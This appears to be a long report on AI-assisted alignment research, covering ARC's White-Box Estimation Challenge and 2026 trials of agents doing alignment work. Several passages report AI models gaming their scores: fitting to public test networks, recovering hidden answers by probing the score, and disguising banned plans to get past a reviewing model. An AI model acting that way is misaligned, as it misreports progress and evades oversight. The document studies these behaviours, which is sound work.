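Experts may also refuse to help. The Association for Human Mathematics, which reportedly has 752 members, responded to the release by urging mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done," it said in a statement quoted in The Indian Express' *‘Mathematicians did not ask for this’*. OpenAI says it will fund workshops and conferences on understanding major AI results. A funder of alignment theory would probably have to budget for reviewers from the start, and would have far fewer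 to choose from.

### How far the results transfer to alignment theory

OpenAI could give its model 4,000 problems because mathematicians had spent generations writing problems down, although the model may have supplied some itself. With that many problems, a company can publish hundreds of results even if most of its attempts fail. If alignment theorists could state 40 well-posed problems of similar difficulty, a 9 percent success rate would produce about four results. Those results might be well worth the money, but theorists would have to write many more problems before they could use a large compute budget this way.

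Mathematics also has a much larger literature than alignment theory. The agents that worked on Navier–Stokes could read a stored copy of the internet, including decades of research on fluids and the recent work of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. A model working on a question about deceptive AI systems would find far fewer theorems to build on. The disadvantage is smaller for questions that reduce to established mathematics, such as those about networks with random weights, where the relevant probability theory is well developed.

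The most important difference may be the standard of success. The Clay Institute's rules fixed what would count as a solution, so a proof of version C settles that version even if it is ugly and offers no insight. A theorem about alignment helps only if its assumptions fit real AI systems and its conclusion addresses the original concern. Sometimes the result alone would be enough. For example, if a model proved that no mechanistic estimator could match sampling on some important class of networks, the Alignment Research Center could change course without understanding every step of the proof. But a proof that an estimator exists would not give the group one to run on a network unless it also showed how to build it.

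## An open contest on a problem from alignment theory

The mathematicians and companies behind those tests and projects chose problems for their mathematical interest rather than their relevance to AI safety. In May 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) opened one of its own problems to the public and encouraged entrants to use AI models on it. The ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is probably the most direct test so far of whether outsiders with AI help can advance a theory group's research. ARC had already formulated the problem, so the contest mainly tests entrants' ability to solve it. However, ARC made a change halfway through that shows how much the formulation still mattered.

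### The task

An entrant's program reads the weights of a random network and predicts the network's average output. The network has $L$ layers of $n$ neurons. Starting from an input $h^{(0)} = X$, it computes

$$h^{(\ell)} = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(W^{(\ell)}h^{(\ell-1)}\right), \qquad \ell = 1,\dots,L,$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The weights and inputs are random, with the same distributions as in ARC's earlier work on such networks. For each neuron $i$ in the last layer, the program must estimate

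$$\mathbb{E}_{X\sim\mathcal{N}(0,I_n)}\left[h_i^{(L)}(X)\right].$$

There is no exact formula for this average, so AIcrowd, the company that hosts the contest, compares each prediction with a reference value. It gets this value by running the network on many random inputs, which participants estimate at about a billion.

The contest had a warm-up and two main rounds. AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* and *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* give the network sizes, the prizes and the number of arithmetic operations a program could use on each network.

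| Round | Neurons per layer | Layers | Operations per network | Prizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | 256 | 8 | 6.8 × 10¹⁰ | None |
| Phase 1 | 256 | 32 | 2.72 × 10¹¹ | $50,000 |
| Phase 2 | 1,024 | 16 | 2.2 × 10¹² | $100,000 |

Running a network once takes about $2n^2L$ operations, so the budget in every round covers roughly 65,000 runs. An entrant with no better method could spend it all on plain sampling. In Phase 1, that gave a mean squared error of about $6.5\times10^{-7}$, or a typical error of 0.0008 per neuron.

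The score also takes account of how much of the budget a program uses:

$$\text{score} = \text{mean squared error} \times \max\left(0.1,\ \frac{\text{operations used}}{\text{budget}}\right).$$

Lower scores are better. Plain sampling doesn't improve its score by using less of the budget, at least down to a tenth of it, because halving the number of samples doubles the error. The public leaderboard uses a fixed set of networks, which entrants could tune their programs to, so AIcrowd decides the prizes by rerunning the programs on new networks.

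### Why ARC encouraged AI use

With ARC's earlier cumulant method, Wu and colleagues beat sampling on networks with four hidden layers, but ARC says that its methods "break down as the depth grows". Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error, relative to the variance of the output, is at most

$$c_K\left(\frac{L}{n}\right)^K,$$

where $K$ is the highest order of cumulant that the method tracks and $c_K$ is a constant. If so, what matters is depth relative to width. The ratio was 1/64 in their experiment with 256 neurons per layer and 1/8 in Phase 1, which makes the bound 512 times larger when $K$ is 3.

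Participants confirmed that the method fails at about this depth. One found that, at width 256, ARC's third-order version gave a 46-fold gain at 4 layers but only a 1.3-fold gain at 32, where it also became unstable. The fourth-order version ran out of memory at 32 layers on a machine with 122 gigabytes.

ARC wanted better algorithms, but it also gave the use of AI models as a reason for holding the contest. In its task description, AIcrowd describes the contest as "partly a test of how far it goes". ARC's research had reached a point where repeatedly trying ideas and scoring them numerically seemed able to make progress on some of its core problems. Models were quickly getting better at this kind of work, and ARC wanted to be ready to use them. It was not sure it could draw general lessons from strong entries written mainly by AI, but thought the attempt was "a worthwhile experiment nonetheless".

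Four-fifths of the prize money in each round goes to the three best-scoring entries. The rest, $10,000 in Phase 1 and $20,000 in Phase 2, goes to the method that ARC thinks most improves its understanding of the problem. The *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* say that ARC is most interested in mechanistic estimates and less interested in methods that rely heavily on sampling, finely tuned constants, careful performance optimisation or opaque AI-optimised code. Clever sampling can still qualify if it depends on an interesting observation about structure, as can AI-written code that people can decipher.

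### Phase 1 and the success of sampling

At least 1,405 submissions from 311 entrants received a score in Phase 1. Much of the public information about their methods comes from *A technique census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026), an unofficial review of participants' write-ups that an entrant prepared with AI help. The census covers only people who chose to publish. One of these participants looked through the 1,405 submissions and found 864 with better scores than their own, nearly all without an explanation of the method.

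The census's scores do at least match the originals where the two can be compared, namely in skye_nygaard (2026), *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation*, *Public #16 → #40 despite a better score*, and *Phase 1 Write-Ups, Team Puffi*.

Most of the best published entries used refined sampling. In these networks, doubling the input doubles the output, so a program can account for the input's length exactly and only has to average over directions. Several teams replaced random directions with a fixed set of 66,048, based on a Kerdock design. The set consists of 129 groups of 256 mutually perpendicular directions, plus the opposite of each direction. Any two directions from different groups are about 86 or 94 degrees apart, so the set is spread very evenly.

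Two participants proved theorems about this arrangement. One, ely2sh, showed that among equally weighted combinations of perpendicular groups, this spacing gives the lowest expected error at every depth. The other, kaileh57, showed that no fixed set of at most 66,048 directions with non-negative weights can improve on it by more than 0.0233 percent at Phase 1's depth, and published a certificate that others can check by computer. Both theorems assume an infinitely wide network, and neither limits what a program could gain by using negative weights or adapting to the particular network.

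The next table compares some Phase 1 results on the public networks.

| Entry | Method | Mean squared error (× 10⁻⁷) | Score (× 10⁻⁷) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best surviving public score | Not published | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| Team Puffi, entry for score | Refined sampling with a mechanistic correction | 1.9 | 0.91 |
| skye_nygaard | Refined sampling | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| Plain sampling | Random inputs | 6.5 | 6.5 |
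| Team Puffi, mechanistic entry | Mechanistic estimate | 27 | 17 |

Small differences in score mean little, because the system that counts operations kept changing. *Monetizing the approach to the moment-propagation frontier* warns that scores are comparable only under the same version, and that the version changed three times in the last three weeks.

Team Puffi's two entries show how the scoring affected mechanistic work. In the mechanistic entry, the team used a technique from cosmology to add a compressed version of the fourth-order information to ARC's third-order method. According to the census, this cut the error at layer 32 by 77 percent compared with ARC's third-order version and by 48 percent compared with the full fourth-order version, with about 1/200 of the computation the full fourth-order version needed. ARC had asked for this kind of progress, but the error was still 7.94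 times that of the best sampling design on the same test networks, and the entry scored worse than plain sampling.

The entry the team built to score well did 18 times better. It still included a mechanistic calculation, which supplied a correction partway through the network and reduced final error by 17.6 percent. Other teams also moved away from formulas. *Variance reduction beats closure refinement* describes a team that switched from a formula-based estimator to refined sampling and scored 23 times better.

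### The removed entries

For much of Phase 1, two entries at the top of the leaderboard had scores that no published method could explain. The best was $9.5\times10^{-11}$, nearly a thousand times better than Team Puffi's. The organisers removed both entries in the final rescoring. The census does not include the organisers' reasons, but participants had already used measurements of the contest's noise to argue that the scores were implausible.

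The removal also changes how to interpret a Phase 1 experiment in which the participant trim_qewas replaced the approximate statistics inside a mechanistic estimator with their true values, computed separately with a lot of computing power. The resulting score shows the most anyone could gain by estimating those statistics better. With perfect means and covariances, the estimator would have come about fifth. With the true values of two more statistics for each neuron, it would have scored $8.2\times10^{-9}$, roughly level with second place.

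*predicting a network without running*, by the census's author, jamesrahenry, concludes that formulas as a class lose Phase 1. But the first-place entry in that comparison was one of those the organisers removed. The best remaining score is $1.8\times10^{-8}$, so a perfect version of the formulas would have won easily. Nobody knew how to calculate the statistics accurately enough within the budget, but that is more encouraging for ARC than if the approach were hopeless.

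### Phase 2 and the return of mechanistic methods

ARC and AIcrowd made the networks wider and shallower for Phase 2, saying this would make methods like ARC's more competitive. The new networks had 16 layers of 1,024 neurons, which returned the ratio of depth to width to 1/64, as in the experiment by Wu and colleagues. Jamesrahenry had measured the depth at which a basic formula-based method stops beating plain sampling. Phase 1's networks were almost exactly at the point where the two methods tie, but at width 1,024 the formula-based method still matched or beat sampling at about 48 layers.

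The new shape reversed the result. The fullest public account is *Everything we tried*, a September write-up by 504aldo, a one-person team then in about tenth place. 504aldo reports that the team's mechanistic estimator scored $5.4\times10^{-9}$, roughly 200 times better than sampling. Sampling performed about as well as before, because the budget still covered about 65,000 runs. The error of third-order methods fell from about $1.2\times10^{-5}$ in Phase 1 to $4.5\times10^{-8}$, a factor of about 270, which is reasonably close to the 512 that the conjecture suggests.

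The team's log shows where the improvement came from. ARC's simple example program, which tracks only means and covariances, had an error of $3.9\times10^{-6}$. The third-order method of Wu and colleagues would have needed 3.7 times the budget. The team rearranged that method's calculation to fit into half the budget, and the error fell by a factor of 88. A shortcut for fourth-order information then halved the error. Almost all later changes reduced the computation needed, which halved the score again without making the estimates more accurate.

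So most of the accuracy came from a method that ARC had already published, once someone reduced the computation it needed. That was useful engineering that ARC might not have had time to do. The fourth-order shortcut is more of a new idea, because it depends on a regularity the paper does not describe.

On 10 September, the leading teams, including Team Puffi, did better still, with errors of $1.7$ to $2.0\times10^{-8}$ while using only about 15 percent of the budget. 504aldo could not work out how, and guessed that they represented the statistics in an entirely different way. Outsiders may eventually find out, because prize winners must open-source their code, according to AIcrowd's *Townhall Summary & Recording*.

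Submissions closed on 17 October, and entrants had another week to finish their write-ups for ARC's prize. The final ranking depends on running the submissions on new networks, which could change the order. When Phase 2 opened, AIcrowd was still doing the equivalent run for Phase 1 and had not decided that round's prizes. A participant on AIcrowd's forum gave 15 November as the date for announcing winners. The organisers also plan a report on the methods, which should make clearer what ARC thinks it has learned.

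### What the models contributed

Participants had to disclose their use of AI. In nearly all the published write-ups from the end of Phase 1, models ran most of the experiments and a person directed them. In *Stabilizing cumulant propagation at depth 32*, Claude proposed experiments, wrote the code and drafted the documents, while a person directed the research and reviewed the results. Claude also wrote all of 504aldo's code. In an 82-page report on another entry, the author said he had not touched a line of code in his editor during the contest.

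People disagree about how much the models achieved without direction. One participant, who says AI did almost all the research, idea generation and experimentation for his entry, recalls that GPT-5.6 Sol found no significant improvement on its own. Another had been stuck for a week with Claude when a long unsupervised run of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, moved him up 10 to 15 places. He described himself as "kind of worthless" in Phase 1. Both accounts are recollections, and neither participant tested how more or less direction would have changed his results.

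The models also found ways to improve the score without improving the method. In one project, GPT-5.5 fitted the program to the public test networks, and the participant found out only because a suspicious improvement led him to ask a second model to check the work. ARC had warned from the start that entrants could cheat the operation counter, for instance by changing numbers held in memory. A participant later found that the counter recorded only about half the computation that one operation required. He reported the bug and declared his own best score invalid. For Phase 2, AIcrowd banned almost all computation outside its counting software and added automated checks, with a person reviewing unresolved cases.

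Participants' backgrounds give some support to the claim that AI lets people with less expertise do theorists' work. Jamesrahenry, a security engineer, finished 133rd on the public leaderboard, but he also measured where sampling outperforms formulas, a question another entrant had raised, and posted the answer within days. Few security engineers could have done that on ARC's problem without help. But an entrant's occupation is weak evidence of their mathematical training, and ARC's paper and published code gave everyone a strong starting point.

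### High scores and understanding

ARC wanted insight that it could apply to other networks, which a good score does not guarantee. In Phase 1, one participant found that multiplying a simple formula's answer by about 0.992 cut its error to a third, matching the accuracy of a full third-order calculation with 1/500 of the computation. A second team independently found nearly the same number. Nobody has derived the number from the mathematics of the network, so ARC cannot tell how it should change with width, depth or training.

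504aldo's fourth-order shortcut is a similar case. At each layer, the program replaces a large table of fourth-order quantities with the covariances multiplied by a single number. This gives an error of $2.23\times10^{-8}$, compared with $2.04\times10^{-8}$ for the full calculation and $4.20\times10^{-8}$ if the program leaves these quantities out. Claude proposed an explanation for why the shortcut works, but 504aldo labelled that explanation as not validated.

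Another participant tested the rule in a different program and found that it fitted well in the first layer but hardly at all by the fifteenth. 504aldo replied that the two programs used different quantities, but admitted that the write-up had confused two versions of the rule. 504aldo then corrected the write-up. The shortcut still improves the estimates. The exchange shows why ARC asked for clear labels on guesses, since a reader of the original write-up could have spent weeks trying to prove the wrong statement.

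Some improvements require little insight. Another person who replied to 504aldo took the published program and changed one constant, which controls how far a fast matrix multiplication method subdivides its work. The score improved by 3.5 percent and the entry rose 14 places. Commenters also noticed 13 exact copies of 504aldo's program under other people's names, so the number of leaderboard entries is a poor guide to how many people were working on the problem independently.

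Some AI-assisted work did produce understanding. The experiments with true statistics showed that errors inside a tuned estimator partly cancel, so correcting one of them can make the answer worse. Putting in the true variances, for example, increased the error 8.5 times. This cancellation explains why many sensible repairs had failed, and knowing about it would help anyone designing a new estimator. 504aldo's list of 25 failed ideas, each with a measured result, could also save other researchers time. Negative results like these take little effort to collect when a model can run an experiment overnight, and theorists seldom have time to document them.

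The census also ends with open questions, such as where the 0.992 comes from and whether negative weights could improve on the Kerdock design. Several are precise enough for other people to work on. An AI-assisted amateur therefore formulated some research questions, though within a framework that ARC had built and on a problem with abundant numerical evidence.

Finding the useful ideas still takes expert time. The published Phase 1 reports include one of 82 pages and another with a 115-page appendix. In the forum thread for andrei_bulzan's *Phase 1 Report, Submission 327801*, Sharada Mohanty of AIcrowd wrote that models had largely written many of the reports, and that most would have benefited from a few more hours of human attention. A member of Team Puffi suggested a ten-page limit. ARC planned to start with the reports on the highest-scoring entries. This saves time but could delay its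 discovery of a good mechanistic idea that scored poorly, like Team Puffi's in Phase 1.

### What search against a metric can do

The contest is good evidence that people with AI help can rapidly improve a well-defined score on a problem from alignment theory. It is also evidence that they will improve whatever the score measures. In Phase 1 entrants mostly improved sampling, even though ARC had said it preferred other methods. The same Team Puffi member doubted that the scoring helped with the real problem, and proposed making sampling too compute-intensive to compete. ARC instead changed two numbers, the width and the depth, and many of the leading entrants moved to the methods it preferred.

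That change took ARC very little time, but choosing it required knowing why cumulant methods fail and which networks would suit them. A funder who had just paid for more AI work on Phase 1 would have got more sampling. This supports the view that theorists' judgement is still necessary, and also the reply that a little of it can direct a lot of other people's work.

The prize money for both phases equals one year's pay at the bottom of ARC's salary range. That figure leaves out AIcrowd's work, the time ARC spends on judging, and the computing that participants paid for themselves. One entrant reported using billions of tokens. A funder who had to pay for all the entrants' computing and time might spend much more.

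The contest cannot show how much of the progress was due to AI, because no comparison group worked without it. Prizes, publicity and shared code could have produced much of the improvement anyway. One participant, who reached many of the same conclusions as the others, said he wrote his notes without a language model but didn't say whether he had used one in the research. A useful comparison would assign entrants with similar training to work with or without AI for the same number of hours. ARC could also have asked one of its own researchers to spend a month on the problem first.

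The contest also cannot show how much a larger number of AI-assisted entrants would add. At least four teams built the full set of 66,048 directions. Jamesrahenry takes such agreement as a sign that the structure was really there. But the 82-page report suggests that entrants may have converged partly because they were asking the same few models. If so, a thousand entrants would explore far fewer ideas than their number suggests, and so would a thousand copies of one model paid for by a funder.

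Another limit is how AIcrowd calculates the right answers. A billion runs give an excellent reference value for an average and would be adequate for an event with a probability of one in a million, but not for a catastrophe with a probability of $10^{-18}$. Before anyone could use AI to search for better methods for such events, ARC would have to construct networks whose answers it already knew, or find some other way to tell a good estimate from a bad one.

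## Trials of AI agents doing alignment research

In ARC's contest, people mostly directed the models and decided what to submit. AI agents had more independence in three trials from 2026, where they chose their own ideas and carried out whole projects on questions in alignment or machine learning. The agents ran experiments, training and testing models instead of proving theorems. The trials are still relevant to theory because they show how agents behave when nobody tells them which idea to pursue.

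### Supervising a stronger model with a weaker one

People may eventually have to supervise AI systems that are more capable than they are. Researchers study a small version of this problem, called weak-to-strong supervision, by training a strong model on labels from a weaker one. The strong model has to learn from the labels without copying the weaker model's mistakes. In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave this problem to nine agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. They measured success by the performance gap recovered:

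$$\text{PGR} = \frac{s-w}{c-w}.$$

Here $s$ is the strong model's score with a given method, $w$ is the weak model's score, and $c$ is the strong model's score after training on correct labels. Suppose the weak model gets 60 percent of answers right and the strong model could reach 80 percent with correct labels. A method that brings the strong model to 75 percent has recovered 0.75 of the gap.

Two of the study's researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods on chat data, where the task was to predict which of two responses people preferred. Their best result was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, using 800 agent-hours and about $18,000 of computing. That money would pay a theorist at the Alignment Research Center's advertised salaries for two to six weeks.

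This comparison gives the agents an advantage. The two authors tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones and submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked. The authors also worked only about 112 hours in total, assuming eight-hour days. But the agents cost $22 an hour, so a funder might not mind that they needed more hours.

The agents' methods did not always work on other kinds of data. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, reports that the best method recovered 0.94 of the gap on mathematics data and 0.47 on coding data. Another method recovered 0.75 of the gap on mathematics but made the strong model worse at coding.

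A trial on Claude Sonnet 4, with Anthropic's production training system, produced no significant improvement. The method in that trial had scored 0.78 on the chat data. It uses Bayes's rule to estimate the correct label $y$ of an example $x$ from the weak model's label $\tilde y$:

$$P(y \mid \tilde y, x) \propto P(\tilde y \mid y, x)\,P(y \mid x).$$

The first factor on the right estimates how often the weak model mislabels examples like $x$. The second comes from the strong model's preferences before training. On the production data, these preferences were too slight to correct many labels. Wen and colleagues suspect that a better way to elicit them would have helped, but they did not try one.

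The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. On the mathematics data, one ignored the weak model and chose the most common answer to each problem. On the coding data, agents ran the programs to see which ones worked. They also recovered hidden test answers by changing a single prediction and checking whether the score rose. The researchers had predicted none of these tricks, and the agents found new ones after each fix. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was as low as about ten over hundreds of hours of work. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified these entries.

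Wen and colleagues argue that many cheap attempts may make up for poor research taste, which would move the bottleneck from proposing ideas to designing good tests. In alignment theory, this would work only where a program can rank the attempts, as one could in ARC's contest. A proof assistant gives less guidance because it rejects nearly complete proofs and hopeless ones alike.

Alignment theory might still benefit indirectly. If agents found a supervision method that worked in many fields, developers could use it to train other agents on research that is harder to grade. The production trial gives little reason to expect such a method soon.

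### Reducing ten known failures

In August, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, reported a larger study of ten ways models misbehave, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training). For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 had up to 48 hours to find a way to train a small open model to behave better. They started from a literature survey written by other agents, and each method got about 30 minutes of training on one GPU.

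Three to five public benchmarks measured each failure. The score was the geometric mean of the fractions $f_i$ of the gap to a perfect result that a method closed on the $k$ benchmarks:

$$S = \left(f_1 f_2 \cdots f_k\right)^{1/k}.$$

A method had to improve every benchmark to score above zero. Closing 60 percent of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third therefore scored zero, while closing 20 percent on all three scored 0.2. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities, but this check was loose. For five of the ten failures, the best method passed despite a drop of 9.5 to 12 points on an instruction-following test.

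The agents reduced all ten failures. Their methods also improved results on a benchmark they had never seen, and kept working on models up to 4.7 times larger. These wider gains depended on the choice of benchmarks. When one team of agents had only a single benchmark for prompt injection (hidden instructions in the material a model reads), it closed 71 percent of the gap there. But the model trained with that method did worse than the untrained model on one related benchmark and barely improved on another.

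Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, covering seven of the ten failures. Each researcher had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year and had written a paper on at least one of the failures. They had up to eight hours per idea and earned $150 an hour, while each agent cost about $4 an hour in model use. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

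The paper does not treat this as a direct comparison, because the human researchers submitted written proposals, which the study's team implemented, and had no chance to see the results and fix what went wrong. The agents tried roughly 150 methods per failure and the scores were noisy, so their best scores were probably partly luck. The scoring rule was also hard on untested ideas, and few researchers would expect the first version of a training method to work. For three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the check on general abilities and scored above zero.

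In a second, more even test of human guidance, Chen and colleagues gave 30 teams of agents a human idea to start from and let 30 others choose their own direction. The guided teams did no better. But all the teams could read the same literature, and Anthropic notes that the agents mostly converged on methods already favoured there. For sycophancy, 98 percent of the methods used one published technique. For deception, the best human idea and the agents' best method used the same basic mechanism.

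The April agents, by contrast, did much better when each had a different starting direction, even a vague one. The evidence on human guidance is therefore mixed. In both studies, the agents could also use a score to correct a bad start. Alignment theorists could give agents less literature to work from and, for most questions, no score.

In another test, a less capable model, Claude Sonnet 5, chose training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65 percent on an automated alignment audit, compared with 72 percent for the released model, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training. This result is more encouraging than that of the April production trial, although Sonnet 5 had been optimising for that same audit.

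A monitor confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In two-thirds of those 39, an agent reran the same method hoping for a luckier score. Rerunning would not help in mathematics, because a proof assistant returns the same result each time. In eight attempts, the agent tried to get a banned plan past the AI model that reviewed proposals by disguising it. This would be a bigger problem for theory, because an agent could use the same tactic to defend a bad definition.

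Another version of the paper has the narrower title *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026). "Well-characterized" here means that someone had already described each failure and built tests for it. Chen and colleagues accept that agents have nothing to optimise against when a failure is too new or too rare to have a benchmark. ARC's main worry is a failure of this kind, in which a model undermines human control only in some rare situation.

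### Two questions without a score

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on questions that had no fixed score. They used the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agents could not look up the answers. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 wrote a paper on each question, with six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing for experiments. The original authors, who had spent months on the same questions, then reviewed the agents' papers as they would conference submissions.

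One question was whether a language model's persona can be broken down into traits and controlled by changing the model's weights. The other was how to build a detector that warns when a model's predictions from tabular data have become less accurate because the data has changed. The persona question is closer to alignment theory because the agent had to decide what a persona consists of and how to measure it.

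The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashed machines, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote two complete papers. The authors rejected both. On a scale from 1 to 6, the persona paper received a 2 and the detector paper a 1.

Africa, who reviewed the persona paper, could not see what its weight-based method was for, since the agent's results showed no advantage over an existing method that acts on the model's internal activity. The five traits, which included "formal" and "cheerful", seemed hand-picked, and the results did not extend to a set of ten. He also thought the main measure might be circular, because the agent had trained the model on text typical of a trait and then counted words typical of that trait.

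Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the detector paper, objected most strongly to its reasoning. The agent had tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they did not work, and concluded that no such signal would, which Nguyen called "a huge leap". The detector it proposed instead largely repeated published methods and performed much worse on real changes in data than on artificial ones. Both reviewers also found the writing hard to follow.

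They did see some merit in the work. The agents' first hypotheses resembled the authors' own early ideas, and Africa thought one result in the persona paper was significant. But the agents struggled when those hypotheses ran into difficulty. The persona agent had set aside 42 hours for exploration but settled on a method after five. The detector agent ruled out six approaches in 14 hours and never tried another, although it had more than four days left.

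The agents regularly asked AI reviewers for feedback. Their own reviewing agent never recommended acceptance, but they responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of starting again. Both agents spent less than half their model budget. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated the detector project with GPT-5.6 Sol, they saw most of the same failures, except that this agent spent its entire $3,000 in just over two days.

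Some of these mistakes would do less harm in theoretical work. If the detector agent had needed to prove formally that no signal could work, a proof assistant would not have accepted a handful of failed attempts as a proof. Testing an exact conjecture on small cases is also safer than relying on one weak experiment, which settles very little, because a single valid counterexample refutes the conjecture. The hand-picked traits are more worrying because they resemble a badly chosen definition, which a proof assistant would not catch.

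### Whether the score explains the difference

The agents succeeded when they had a numerical score and failed when experts judged their work, but the trials differed in other ways too.

| | Wen and colleagues | Chen and colleagues | Kirgis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Agents and time | Nine for five days | Five for up to 48 hours per failure | One main agent for six days per question |
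| Cost | $18,000 in total | About $4 per agent-hour in model use | Up to $3,000 per question in model use |
| Human comparison | Two people tuning known methods for a week | Untested proposals from 28 researchers | The standard of a leading conference |
| Result | 0.97 against 0.23 | Agents ahead on all seven failures | Both papers rejected |

The agents did well in Chen's study and badly in Kirgis's, but both studies used Claude Opus 4.8, so a difference in model cannot explain the results. A difference in budget is also unlikely to explain them. Chen's five agents worked for 48 hours at $4 an hour each, which cost $960 in total, less than the agents in Kirgis's trial had available.

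The score probably explains part of the difference. Chen's agents could see after each attempt whether a change had helped. The agents in Kirgis's trial got feedback that mixed serious objections with minor ones, and another "weak reject" gave them little idea whether the latest draft was better than the one before.

A score also makes repeated attempts practical. Chen and colleagues reported the best of about 150 methods for each failure, while the experts in Kirgis's trial graded one paper per question. The experts might have found something better among 150 papers, but reading them at one per day would have taken 150 working days.

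The standard of success also differed. Chen's agents had to improve benchmark results, which they could do by refining published methods, whereas Nguyen marked the detector paper down partly because it repeated earlier work. Some of the winning methods in Chen's study might therefore have received poor reviews as conference papers, even though they worked.

The most important difference for theory may be how much work people did before the agents started. Chen and colleagues defined each failure, chose its benchmarks and checked them by hand. The agents in Kirgis's trial had to choose their own data and measures, and many of the reviewers' most serious complaints were about those choices. Expert judgement may only have revealed the agents' weakness at making them. In practice, the method of evaluation is hard to separate from the amount of preparation, because a good score usually exists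 only after someone has formulated the problem.

Bias could have affected the results in either direction. Wen, Chen and their colleagues tested Claude in a research programme run by its developer. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of their core team are known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement is imminent. Their reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. Africa had also forecast in March that AI would improve only gradually at formalisation. But the AI reviewers raised many of the same objections, so bias probably doesn't fully explain them.

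Researchers could separate these effects by giving the same question to two groups of agents. For the detector question, they could collect examples of harmful and harmless changes in data, let one group score its detectors on them, and give the other group only the written question. Experts would review the papers without knowing which group wrote them. The comparison would need many more than two questions, because agents' results vary from run to run. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test more papers and newer models, including Claude Opus 5.

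Both of Kirgis's questions were experimental, and the agents still had trouble with them, so Carlsmith's distinction between checkable and conceptual research does not explain the rejections either.

A search for trials published since September 2026 found none in which agents worked on a theoretical or conceptual alignment task, though one may exist. A theory group could adapt Kirgis and colleagues' design by giving an agent the informal concern behind an unpublished definition, asking it to propose its own definition, and grading the result. Model use would cost at most a few thousand dollars per question. Finding reviewers would be harder, because the field is small and each review in Kirgis and colleagues' trial took experts days.

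## What theorists report and what their groups plan

Theorists know better than anyone which parts of their work AI has taken over, but those who discuss it in public are usually also raising money or hiring. Christiano describes ARC's use of AI in *Returning to ARC*, which also advertises two jobs there. Christiano (2026) speaks only for himself in the public lecture series *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, but he sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and its safety and security committee. What he and his colleagues say they do with AI is better evidence than what they hope to do, though neither measures AI's effect on their work.

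### How ARC uses AI now

Christiano writes that language models can increasingly automate ARC's technical work, which for now means that researchers work with extensive AI assistance. He does not estimate how much time it saves them. An ARC researcher wrote that conceptual and theoretical progress in 2025 was already the fastest since 2022, so any further increase might partly have other causes, and a simple comparison of output before and after would not measure AI's effect.

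Antena 3's *Un geniu al fizicii lucrează la formula care ar putea opri apocalipsa*, a Romanian retelling of a New York Times profile, describes in detail how Winer used ChatGPT on a conjecture about simplified networks that he could not prove. He asked for a concise and unambiguous statement of the conjecture and got two pages of mathematics 77 seconds later. He then asked for a proof or a disproof, and told the model not to use tricks to get around the spirit of the problem. It replied that the conjecture was plausibly true and added several pages of partial arguments. Winer told it to try harder and search the literature, and it ran for more than two hours. He later asked it to look harder for counterexamples, using as many agents as it could.

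Writing out the conjecture was a small piece of formulation, though Winer already knew what he wanted to state. His warning about cheap tricks shows that he expected a specification gap, in which the written statement would allow proofs he would find worthless. One episode from a newspaper profile is weak evidence of how often such requests succeed.

During the two-hour run, Winer solved another problem on his whiteboard, read a paper on number theory and directed eight AI agents that were doing research for him. The number of agents a theorist can direct depends on how long each one works alone and how long its results take to read. As an illustration, suppose that each agent returns a result every 120 minutes and that Winer needs 15 minutes to assess it. He can then keep up with

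$$\frac{120}{15} = 8 \text{ agents},$$

and has no time left for anything else. A funder who paid for 80 agents would help him only if they could work alone for ten times as long, or if a program discarded nine-tenths of their results before he saw them.

### The automation lead

In August 2026, ARC was recruiting an automation lead to build such programs. Earlier, it had accepted only tentative expressions of interest from automation engineers, with no timeline for whether or when it would hire one. A listing on Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board* matches the job's title and city but doesn't name the employer. It gives a salary of $200,000 to $600,000, and the top of that range is 50% more than the most ARC has advertised for a researcher.

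According to the listing's AI-written description, the lead would build scaffolds (harnesses like ProofCouncil) for difficult mathematical research. The lead would also build tools for ARC's researchers, test new models as they appear, and decide with the researchers which parts of their work to automate first. Christiano adds that the lead would secure access to models and compute.

ARC needs its own tests because a model that can prove self-contained statements may be no help with a half-formed conjecture. It could base some of these tests on its past work. For example, a tester could give a model the first version of the matching sampling principle and see whether it finds the flaw. ARC has published that flaw, so models may have read about it, and mistakes from unpublished notes would make better tests. ARC could also use the tests to compare how its researchers perform with and without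 AI help, which would be more informative to funders than any general statement about automation.

### Why Christiano is not waiting for better models

Christiano sees a reason for theory groups to spend money on research now rather than save it and wait, even if AI will soon do the technical work. His reason concerns a future in which existing alignment methods have failed and governments or companies are delaying more powerful AI while researchers look for another approach. He expects such a delay to last months or years, but probably less than four years.

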